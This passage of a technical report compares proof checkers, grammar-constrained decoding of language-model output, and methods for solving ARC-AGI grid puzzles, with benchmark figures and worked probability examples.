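- If 100 are correct, it accepts those and 45 wrong ones, so 31% are wrong.
- If 10 are correct, it accepts those and about 50 wrong ones, so 83% are wrong.

The grader is the same in all three cases, but it becomes less useful as the problems get harder, which is when people need it most. If three graders had to agree and their errors were independent, they would accept about one wrong proof in every eight batches of 1,000 in the last case. If the graders share blind spots, as models from one family may, requiring agreement could bring almost no improvement. Lean would accept no wrong proofs in any of the cases, provided that its kernel and the formal statement of the theorem are correct.

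Anthropic's Olympiad test of Claude Opus 5 provides little evidence of how often such graders err. Human experts marked six of the proofs that the model graders had accepted and found them all correct, but the sample is small. Even if 39% of the accepted proofs had been wrong, six chosen at random would all have been correct about one time in 20. The test also included few wrong proofs, perhaps none, so it could not measure well how often the graders would accept one.

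OpenAI used a looser procedure in February 2026 for First Proof, a challenge that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes a back-and-forth between its model and ChatGPT to verify the proofs, and says people chose the best of a few attempts at some problems. The company said the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation, and it does not produce an error rate.

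Lean and learned graders complement each other. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the paper, but a learned grader can try. A model asked to compare each formal statement with the paper's might well have flagged the 38 theorems in the October release whose code leaves out the main result. Its errors would matter less in this comparison, since a person could check the same few lines.

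### Does the checker count against Sutton?

People wrote Lean's kernel by hand, and no learned system has replaced it. It has become more valuable as models have improved, whereas Stockfish's hand-written evaluation became less valuable. Models can write more proofs when given more computation, but the number that mathematicians can read doesn't grow with it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this kind of limit a "trust bottleneck". Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon, told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies now see combining machine learning's insights with mathematics' precision as the key to general intelligence.

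Yet the kernel contains almost no knowledge of how to find a proof. It has the rules of logic but nothing about primes, circuits or spheres, so it passes the test from the comments on Brooks's post, because it rules out wrong answers without excluding right ones. Sutton advised leaving discovery to general methods, and here the models make the discoveries. OpenAI's August results came before the Lean proofs, and more than half of the October manuscripts had no Lean code. Models also don't need special training to use the checker. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

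Mathlib is a harder case for Sutton's argument because it is a library of human knowledge that models constantly draw on. More than 700 people have contributed to its nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. But models have also begun to write their own libraries, including the one behind Axiom's classification proof, and Anthropic's Fermat proof is already five times as long as Mathlib. If Sutton is right, the model-written libraries should eventually outperform Mathlib.

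Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but warn that rushing it could do lasting damage. Experts have read Mathlib's definitions carefully, so a short statement built on them is easy to trust. If a theorem rests on thousands of definitions nobody has read, its proof is just as certain, but it is much harder to know what the theorem says.

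## Forcing a language model's output to follow a grammar

Unlike Lean, which checks a proof after a model has written it, constrained decoding works while the model is still writing, blocking every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break a stated grammar. The household planner in the robot experiments used this technique to restrict a language model to the actions possible at that moment.

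Developers mostly use constrained decoding to produce JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data. A booking program needs the destination and the date in particular fields, and it may crash if the model adds a greeting. Developers describe the form they want in a JSON Schema, which lists the fields, their types and which are required. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer interfaces that enforce such schemas.

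### From a schema to a list of permitted tokens

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the method with a schema for an object that has a single field, "value", which must hold a number. The software that enforces the schema, called the engine, goes through these steps:

1. It translates the schema into a grammar. Here the grammar says that the output is `{"value": `, then a number, then `}`.
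2. It compiles the grammar into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The state after `{"value": ` permits a digit or a minus sign. The state after a digit permits another digit, a decimal point or the closing brace, among other things.
3. Before each token, it finds which tokens in the model's vocabulary the current state permits. The rest form the mask.
4. It sets the probability of every masked token to zero and renormalises, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.
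5. It picks a token from these probabilities, moves the automaton to its new state and returns to step 3.

Suppose that after `{"value": ` the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a quotation mark, which would start writing the number as text. It gives 0.3 to "4", 0.1 to "5" and 0.1 to various words. Of these, the grammar allows only the two digits. Their probabilities add up to 0.4, so dividing each by 0.4 raises "4" to 0.75 and "5" to 0.25.

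Step 3 is hard because the grammar's symbols, such as braces and numbers, don't always match the model's tokens. A single token may cover half a field name, or the end of a number and the brace after it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in these engines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one solution, which is to compute the permitted tokens for every state in advance so that each step needs only a table lookup. In 2024, OpenAI's engine took up to a minute to prepare a complex new schema, but could then reuse the result.

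An automaton with a fixed number of states can't match arbitrarily deep nested brackets, because it can only count up to a fixed limit. OpenAI therefore uses a context-free grammar, whose parser keeps a list of the brackets still open.

The guarantee does not hold if the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches its length limit before finishing the object. OpenAI also supports only a subset of JSON Schema.

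### Coverage and speed

Engines vary widely in how much of JSON Schema they support. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 real schemas for *JSONSchemaBench*, about two thirds of them from public code on GitHub, and tested six engines. The table gives the share of schemas for which Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, produced valid output on its own and with each of four of these engines.

| Schemas | No mask | Guidance | Llamacpp | XGrammar | Outlines |
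|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| GitHub, easy | 65% | 86% | 75% | 79% | 59% |
| GitHub, medium | 38% | 69% | 57% | 52% | 29% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 39% | 28% | 3% |

Outlines did worse than no mask on three of the four sets, mainly because it exceeded the time limits. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to compile a schema and 40 more to generate the output. OpenAI's engine accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but every output it produced for that 9% was valid.

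An engine that is too loose lets invalid output through, and one that is too strict blocks valid output. Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar was too loose at least once in 38 categories, and Llamacpp was too strict at least once in 18. Guidance did best overall, with at least one test too loose in 1 category and too strict in 7. The benchmark is hosted in the Guidance project's code repository, so its makers had an interest in that ranking, though anyone can rerun the tests.

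A mask can also save time. Once the model has written `{"val`, the schema leaves only one way to finish the field name, and the engine can fill it in without running the network. With Llama 3.1 8B on the function-call schemas, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the model alone. Outlines took 30.3, plus 3.5 seconds to compile each schema. Chavan (2026) later found, in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, that XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to compile a schema and slowed generation by less than 4% on most models.

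### How the mask distorts probabilities

A subtler flaw of the mask is that step 3 checks only whether a token *can* lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Suppose "ax" and "by" are the only valid outputs. The model begins with "a" with probability 0.9, and after "a" it writes "x" with probability 0.01. It begins with "b" with probability 0.1, and after "b" it writes "y" with probability 0.9.

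- Left alone, the model writes "ax" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "by" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The other 90.1% of its outputs are invalid.
- If we keep only the valid outputs, "ax" makes up 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%, and "by" about 91%.
- With the mask, both "a" and "b" are legal first tokens, so the model still begins with "a" 90% of the time. Then "x" is the only legal continuation, and renormalising raises it from 0.01 to 1. The system writes "ax" 90% of the time.

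The mask has reversed the model's ranking of the outputs. After "a", the model would nearly always have continued differently, but the mask forces it into an ending it had given very low probability.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed this with a real model, Mixtral. When asked for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only five-digit strings, of which 00000 was the only one beginning with 0. The model began with 0 about half the time and then had to write 00000, and only 30% of its outputs ended in 1. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give an example in ordinary English. If no word may exceed five letters, a model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without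 breaking the rule, but then it has no good way to continue.

The distortion depends on how much probability the mask removes. If the model wrote "x" after "a" with probability 0.99 instead of 0.01, correct conditioning would produce "ax" 90.8% of the time, and masking would produce it 90% of the time. Park's prompt did not mention the five-digit grammar, so the model could not account for it. When the schema is in the prompt, a strong model puts little probability on invalid tokens, so the mask distorts the output little.

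### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to let the model write freely, discard invalid outputs and try again. The valid outputs then keep exactly the relative probabilities the model gave them. If a fraction *Z* of outputs is valid, this takes 1/*Z* attempts on average, or about ten in the example above. A weak model writing in a long, strict format can need too many attempts for this to be practical, while a model whose outputs are valid 93% of the time needs 1.08 on average.

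Park and colleagues' grammar-aligned decoding keeps the mask but learns from each output how much probability the mask removed. Suppose the first output is "ax". The algorithm records that only 0.01 of the probability after "a" was legal, and lowers the weight of "a" from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The weight of "b" is still 0.1, so the next output begins with "a" 0.009 / 0.109 = 8.3% of the time. After the algorithm also outputs "by", the weight of "b" falls to 0.09 and the probability of "ax" rises to the correct 9.1%.

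Real grammars have far more branches than this. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 outputs for each test problem, and on some problems the proportions had hardly improved by the end. On one program-writing problem the method gave 1,588 correct answers against 12 for the plain mask, but on another it gave 69 against 363. The two methods solved nearly the same set of problems. The distortion is real, but correcting it did not reliably produce better programs from the 7-billion-parameter model they used.

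Sequential Monte Carlo sampling corrects the weights within a single request by writing many copies of the output at once. Of 100 copies, about 90 begin with "a" and 10 with "b". At the next token, the mask forces "x" on the first group and "y" on the second. The algorithm then multiplies each copy's weight by the probability the model gave to legal tokens, which is 0.01 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. The "ax" copies then have a total weight of 0.9 and the "by" copies 9, so "ax" again has its proper share of 9.1%. In longer texts, the algorithm also resamples along the way, dropping copies that have reached a dead end and duplicating promising ones.

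The method needs extra copies. With only five, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all of them begin with "a", and reweighting cannot then bring "by" back. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, estimate that it takes about as much computation as beam search, an older method that also keeps several partial outputs. The method can also use checks that are too slow to run on every token, such as executing half-written code. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested it on data-science code, database queries, molecule design and inferring goals, and report that small open models using it beat models more than eight times their size.

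A newer remedy adds a small learned part to the symbolic one. The ideal correction for each token is the probability that the model will produce a valid output after writing that token. In the example, that is 0.01 for "a" and 0.9 for "b". In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a very small model to predict this probability from the state of the engine's parser and the candidate token, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. The method's outputs were four to five times closer to the correct distribution than the plain mask's, measured by KL divergence. It took at most 1.25 times as long as the mask, whereas Park's method was up to 20 times slower. *GrammarRL* (2026) makes the correction during training instead, by applying reinforcement learning to the language model with the mask switched on.

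### Does a required format hurt reasoning?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models answered in free text, in free text that they then converted to the target format, in JSON requested by the prompt, or in JSON mode, an interface setting that enforces valid JSON but not a particular schema. Tam and colleagues used nine versions of each prompt to allow for the effects of wording. Stricter formats generally gave lower accuracy on the reasoning tasks, but on classification tasks JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

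One cause was the order of the fields. On a task that involved joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time. A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. A mask that required the reasoning to come first would have prevented this.

Many of the other losses occurred when models were only asked for a format, with no mask to enforce it. When the prompt spelled out a JSON schema, Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 87% to 23%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 75% to 49%. Tam and colleagues report that 60% of Claude's JSON answers on GSM8K could not be parsed, so much of its loss was probably due to broken JSON, which a mask would prevent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON was almost never broken, so its loss must have another cause.

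They later tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's full schema enforcement:

| Task | Free text | JSON by request | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

Enforcing a schema scored higher than JSON mode on every task, and it either beat free text or came within three points of it. Free-text scores varied by about four points from one prompt to another, so the differences between schema enforcement and free text mean little.

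Will Kurt, of a company that makes constrained-decoding software, blamed the original losses on poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3.1 8B with his prompts and a schema that put the reasoning first. The model scored 80.1% on GSM8K without a mask and between 81.6% and 83.8% with the four engines. None of the engines lowered the score on the other two tasks either. The gains are small, but these results rule out a large penalty when the prompt and schema are sensible. Geng and colleagues still describe how a mask could cause an error. If a model is about to write "89,000" and the mask forbids commas in numbers, the model may write "890000" instead.

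Since then, researchers have mostly worked on leaving the model's reasoning unconstrained. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, and only then switch on the mask. They report accuracy gains over free text of up to 27% across several datasets. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has the model write a complete draft without constraints and then a constrained answer based on the draft, which uses extra tokens. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) describes software for running models that keeps the grammar off while a separate program signals that it does not yet apply.

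A mask that stays on throughout can do more damage in an agent, a model that calls outside tools as it works. Many models call a tool by writing a special tag, which a JSON grammar doesn't include. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that the model then cannot call the tool, even when the task requires it.

### Whether strong models still need the mask

On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, GPT-4 from June 2023 scored below 40%. By August 2024, a new GPT-4o trained to understand schemas scored 93% without a mask and 100% with one. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models that had the schema in their prompts but no enforcement. The models had to extract facts from short texts, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. The study also tested three of the models with enforcement turned on, using the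 115 meeting transcripts.

| Test | Model | Valid without mask | Valid with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, complex schemas | GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| Chavan, 14 tasks | Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% |
| Chavan, 14 tasks | Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Singh and colleagues, 5,000 short texts | GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | not tested |
| Singh and colleagues, transcripts | GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% |
| Singh and colleagues, transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% |
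| Singh and colleagues, transcripts | Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3% | 86.9% |

On short texts, some learned models are now almost as reliable as a grammar mask at following a schema, as Sutton would expect. GPT-5.4 broke the schema once or twice in 5,000 attempts, but the median model of the 21 broke it in 2.5% of cases.

Without enforcement, all three models failed on 13% to 23% of long transcripts. The mask improved both Gemini models by nearly ten percentage points, but no model reached 100%, and GPT-5.4 failed on about seven more transcripts than before. Singh and colleagues do not explain this. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so some outputs may have been cut off, which is one of the exceptions OpenAI lists. Stronger models released since this test may fail less often.

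Whether a small failure rate matters depends on how many calls a system makes. If a task needs 100 valid outputs in a row, a model that is right 97.5% of the time completes it 8% of the time, and one that is right 99.97% of the time completes it 97% of the time. But a program can quickly detect invalid JSON and ask the model again. If the failures are independent, allowing one retry per call raises the weaker model's chance from 8% to 94%. Better models need fewer retries, and retrying avoids the mask's distortion. For the strongest models on easy schemas, a validator that checks the finished output could replace the mask. The validator is still a symbolic component, as VAL was for the language models' plans, but it is simpler than the mask.

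Retrying works less well when a model makes the same mistake each time. Chavan found that small models did this even when he varied the randomness of the output. On his tasks, a one-billion-parameter model with a mask got 98.6% of the content right, while a three-billion-parameter model got 77.7% right without a mask and 99.1% with one. In code generation, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that constraints that match the task help a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. The gain from a mask shrinks as models grow, so masks are most useful to people who run small models on cheap hardware.

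The companies with the largest models still sell grammar-constrained output. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a developer documentation page, warns that without this feature, Claude can produce malformed JSON even when prompted carefully.

### Valid but wrong

A mask guarantees only the form of the output. In one of the meetings that Singh and colleagues used, the speakers gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model filled in the field as "25 to 35". No schema could catch the error, because the JSON is valid, the field has the right type, and the ages are plausible. Lean has the same limit, since a proof can be valid for a statement that nobody meant. But a theorem's statement at least specifies something about its content, while a schema usually requires only that the age range be text.

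Singh and colleagues measured the percentage of values each model got exactly right. The best scores were 83.0% on short texts, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on transcripts. The scoring is strict, because "United States" counts as wrong where the answer key has "American", and a list in the wrong order loses most of its marks. Even so, valid output clearly often contains wrong values.

Enforcing the schema barely changed this. On transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 23.7% of values correct to 27.0%, but most of that gain came from the mask making more answers valid, since an invalid answer scores zero on every value. Dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid answers gives the accuracy among valid answers alone, which was about 27.6% without the mask and 28.2% with it. The same calculation gives 24.6% and 24.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 20.7% and 21.4% for GPT-5.4.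 Because the accuracy of valid answers barely changed, the mask's distortion also seems to have done little harm here.

Newer models have not helped much either. Across all three kinds of source, GPT-4.1 got 78.3% of values right, GPT-5 76.9% and GPT-5.4 79.8%. Singh and colleagues conclude that scaling alone has not closed the gap. They turned reasoning off or to its minimum on every model, so their test leaves out the ability that has improved most between these generations.

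A mask can correct both form and content where the two overlap. In one of Chavan's tasks, two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The mask forced them to write 4.98, and their score went from zero to full marks. In another task, a model had to search the web and then send an email. Qwen3 0.6B only searched, with or without the mask, because the schema accepted a single action. With the mask, Llama 3.2 1B produced both actions and scored full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

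A schema can even cause an error if it requires a date of birth and the document doesn't contain one. The model then has to write a date anyway, because the mask permits nothing else. The developer can avoid this by allowing an empty value. The person who writes the schema supplies this kind of knowledge about what the documents contain and what the next program needs. The engine that enforces the schema has no built-in knowledge of receipts or meetings, and works for any schema it supports.

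Models have also begun to write the constraints. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) limits the grammar and vocabulary of a small model's text to suit a language learner's level. In some of its experiments, a large model is given a description of the constraint, writes a program to enforce it, and immediately tests the program by using it to steer the small model.

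## Grid puzzles: program search and language models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) has a hidden rule that the solver must find, whereas the author of a JSON schema states in advance what a valid output looks like. François Chollet, whom Marcus quoted on hybrid systems, published the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new from very few examples. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid.

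Here is a small puzzle of this kind, easier than most real ones. The digits stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell.

```
Example 1:   1 0 0       0 0 1
             1 2 0   →   0 2 1

Example 2:   0 0 3       3 0 0
             0 4 3   →   3 4 0

Test:        5 6 0 0
             5 0 0 0   →   ?
```

The rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, so the answer has 0 0 6 5 in the top row and 0 0 0 5 in the bottom row. A solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong.

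Each puzzle has its own rule, so a developer can't write all the rules in advance, and a network can't learn one puzzle's rule from the others. The rules use only concepts nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the average person's score at 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025.

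### Three test sets and two kinds of test

ARC-AGI-2 has three test sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public set, so developers can tune a system to it, and a language model may have been trained on its puzzles. The semi-private set is secret, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has to send its puzzles to a company's servers to test that company's model. The private set stays on the contest's own machines. ARC Prize tried to make the three sets equally hard, so that a score on one would predict a score on another.

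ARC Prize holds a yearly contest on the website Kaggle, where entries run offline on fixed hardware. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry built for the usual limits of four L4 graphics processors and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, or three minutes a puzzle. On its *Leaderboard*, ARC Prize values the computation at $50 for 120 puzzles, about 42 cents each. Scores on the private set decide the prizes, and winners must publish their code. Commercial models can't run offline, so ARC Prize tests them on the semi-private set and lists any system that costs less than $10,000 to run.

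Kaggle's "public leaderboard" has a misleading name. It shows scores on hidden puzzles, not on the public set.

### Searching through programs

Program synthesis means finding a program that reproduces given examples. In its oldest form on ARC, people write a set of operations that the puzzles seem to need, such as mirroring a grid, filling an enclosed area or keeping only the largest shape. The computer chains these operations into programs, runs each one on the example inputs, and keeps those that reproduce every example output. The mirror puzzle needs only one operation, but most puzzles need several.

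With 50 operations there are 50 choices at each step, so the number of programs grows very fast with their length.

- Length 2: 50² = 2,500
- Length 4: 50⁴ = 6,250,000
- Length 6: 50⁶ = 15,625,000,000

Suppose a computer can test 10,000 programs a second. It can test every program of length 2 in a quarter of a second and every program of length 4 in about ten minutes, but length 6 takes 18 days. In the contest's three minutes, it would finish length 3 and about a quarter of length 4. A computer a thousand times as fast would finish length 5 and about a tenth of length 6.

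Writing more operations doesn't solve the problem. Doubling the set to 100 gives more rules a short program, but it also means there are 64 times as many programs of length 6 to try. This is an example of Sutton's third reason for distrusting built-in knowledge, since the extra knowledge helps solve some puzzles but makes extra computation less useful on the others.

Search nevertheless suited the early contests. A handful of examples is far too few to train a network in the usual way, but a search needs no training and can check every guess exactly against those examples. The 2020 winner, Icecuber, searched over hand-written grid operations. Larger language models did not rival this approach for years. According to ARC Prize, developers scaled up these models 50,000-fold, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly moved until late 2024.

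A network can make the search much shorter by ranking the operations. If it gives the right operation a probability of one in five at each step, compared with one in 50 for a blind guess, finding a six-step program takes 5⁶ = 15,625 attempts on average, one-millionth as many. AlphaZero uses move probabilities the same way in chess. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a survey of ARC methods, says that researchers first used networks this way in program search when they adapted DreamCoder, a system in which a learned model guides the search.

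ARC-AGI-2 was designed to defeat blind search. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that its designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more hidden rules in each puzzle. Combining rules lengthens the program a solver must find, and the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with length.

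### Training on the puzzle's own examples

A network can also predict the answer grid directly, without writing a program. It reads the example pairs and the test input as one sequence and outputs the answer cell by cell. Training on other puzzles teaches it about grids and shapes but not the rule of the new puzzle, so contestants began to use test-time training, which continues training during the test on the new puzzle's examples. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* dates the first successful entries of this type to 2023.

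In the mirror puzzle, the system can hide the output of Example 2 and train the network to predict it from Example 1, then do the reverse. Turning and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each exercise, and swapping the colours gives many more. With 100 colourings, one puzzle yields 2 × 8 × 100 = 1,600 exercises. A quarter-turn changes the rule to mirroring from top to bottom, but the exercise is still valid because the examples all follow the same rule.

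The same transformations also help at the end. The system answers several versions of the test puzzle, converts each answer back to the original orientation and colours, and submits the most common ones. This helps because a grid can be wrong in many ways, so wrong answers tend to match each other less often than correct ones do.

*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that voting over altered versions of each puzzle raised accuracy on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles 2.6-fold, and that test-time training raised it a further threefold, for a combined gain of nearly eightfold. The method won the 2023 ARCathon contest and had the highest score on the private puzzles in 2024.

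The network seems to learn the rule from the examples, rather than just benefiting from extra training on grids. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-1 by training on examples with the same structure but wrong outputs, and the gain disappeared.

Nobody writes rules for this method, but people did supply the knowledge that a puzzle stays solvable when it is rotated or recoloured. Sutton would rather not build in this kind of symmetry, but it helped a lot and took very little work.

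### Language models that write the program

A language model can write an ordinary Python program for each puzzle, so nobody has to decide on a set of operations in advance. For the mirror puzzle, it might write this:

```
def solve(grid):
    return [row[::-1] for row in grid]
```

The expression `row[::-1]` reverses a row. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had GPT-4o write many programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), which recounts this, warns that a program can pass this check and still fail on the test input. This one does:

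```
def solve(grid):
    return [[row[-1]] + row[1:-1] + [row[0]] for row in grid]
```

The program swaps the first and last cells of each row and leaves the middle unchanged. On a grid three cells wide, that is the same as mirroring, so the program fits both examples. The test grid is four cells wide, and the program gives 0 6 0 5 in the top row instead of 0 0 6 5.

The value of checking programs against the examples depends on how often wrong programs also fit them. If 10% of a model's programs are right, 1% are wrong but fit the examples, and the rest don't fit, a single guess succeeds 10% of the time. Now suppose the model writes 30 programs and submits one that fits. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.89³⁰, or 97%, and 10 in 11 of those that fit are right, so the system succeeds about 88% of the time. If 5% of the programs are wrong but fit the examples, the success rate falls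 to 66%.

If a stronger model writes a correct program 90% of the time and a wrong program that passes the check still 1% of the time, the check raises its success rate to about 99%. That is a gain of nine points, compared with 78 for the weak model using the same interpreter.

Developers soon had the models revise their programs as well. In 2025 Jeremy Berman had a model write candidate rules, score them against the examples and improve the best. An earlier version of his system wrote Python and scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2025 version used Grok 4 and wrote its rules in plain English. As Berman describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, the model writes 30 candidate rules, revises each of the best five separately, then writes five more that pool the best ideas. This version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 a puzzle, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

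A model has to apply an English rule because no interpreter can run it, so checking the rule against the examples is no longer exact. Berman accepted this because English can express things that are awkward to write in code. His higher scores don't show that English is better, though, because he also changed the model.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call this pattern a refinement loop and consider it the defining theme of 2025. The startup Poetiq built a well-known example in which the model writes code for a puzzle, the system runs and checks it, and the model fixes the errors. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports a complaint that such a solver was specific to ARC and might not transfer to other tasks. Poetiq replied that a general system had built the specialised solver.

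### From 17% to 97.5%

The 2024 contest still used ARC-AGI-1, and test-time adaptation was the dominant approach. The MindsAI team scored 55.5% on the private set but didn't publish its code, so the prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

Weeks later, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within ARC Prize's cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. That is a gain of roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase in computation, close to AlphaProof's rate on Olympiad problems. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that ARC puzzles have a narrow structure, with a fixed format and a single correct answer, and that a system can exploit this structure without exploring anything. Chollet himself had said the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI".

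Scores then fell on the harder ARC-AGI-2. At its launch, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted by Willison (2025), announced that pure language models scored 0% and reasoning systems only single digits. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports semi-private scores from May 2025 for three systems: the 2020 contest winner, which used hand-written search; the 2024 winner, which used test-time training; and the released version of o3, which used long reasoning. All three scored below 5%, a range the paper describes as mostly noise.

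| System | Date tested | Method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber | May 2025 | Search over hand-written operations | 17.0% | 1.6% | Semi-private |
| ARChitects | May 2025 | Direct prediction with test-time training | 56.0% | 2.5% | Semi-private |
| o3 (medium) | May 2025 | Language model | 53.0% | 3.0% | Semi-private |
| NVARC | November 2025 | Fine-tuned small language model | not tested | 24.03% | Private |
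| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Language model | 97.5% | 90.4% | Semi-private |
| Fields Model | December 2026 | Offline contest entry | not tested | 91.25% | Private |

NVARC, by Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model. ARC Prize (2025) put its cost at about 20 cents a puzzle. Model-written programs did badly under the same contest limits. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes three months of work on such programs that ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private set.

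Commercial models improved faster. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at its highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) calls this competitive with earlier leaders at a slightly higher cost. ARC Prize varied only how long the model reasoned, and no outside team had built an ARC solver around it.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, published four months earlier, had found that every system it compared lost between 23% and 77% of its score when it moved from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. It described the pattern as universal, regardless of scale or design. Opus 5 lost 7%, so the weakness that people had blamed on the whole approach varies in degree from system to system.

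Some of the progress may reflect familiarity with the format. Chollet and colleagues warn that reasoning models' performance still depends on what they learned in training, which can contaminate a benchmark even if its test puzzles stay secret. The harm is probably limited, because each test puzzle has its own rule. But a model that has trained on many ARC-like puzzles is no longer facing an unfamiliar kind of task, so a score of 90% in 2026 doesn't measure quite what Chollet set out to measure in 2019.

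### The offline contest of 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its last ARC-AGI-2 contest on 4 December 2026. The threshold for the grand prize was 85% on the private set within Kaggle's limits, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had promised the prize to the top score even if no entry reached it. Four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The best score a year earlier was 24.03%.

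Chen's score is less than a point above Opus 5's, about one puzzle out of 120, and the two came from different test sets, so they don't justify ranking one system above the other. Remarkably, though, a system running on four modest graphics processors scored about as high as a leading company's model from five months earlier.

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works. Frieder (2026) describes a rival entry in more detail in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. The entry is built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, and scored 87.22% on Kaggle's public leaderboard. Several agents, each in its own workspace, write and test Python programs for a puzzle. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

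Much of Frieder's work went into shrinking the model to fit. He removed some of its experts (sections of the network that handle different inputs), stored the rest at three bits per number, and trained the smaller model to imitate the original. One of his two final submissions also used weights he had improved by reinforcement learning on recordings of the agents at work.

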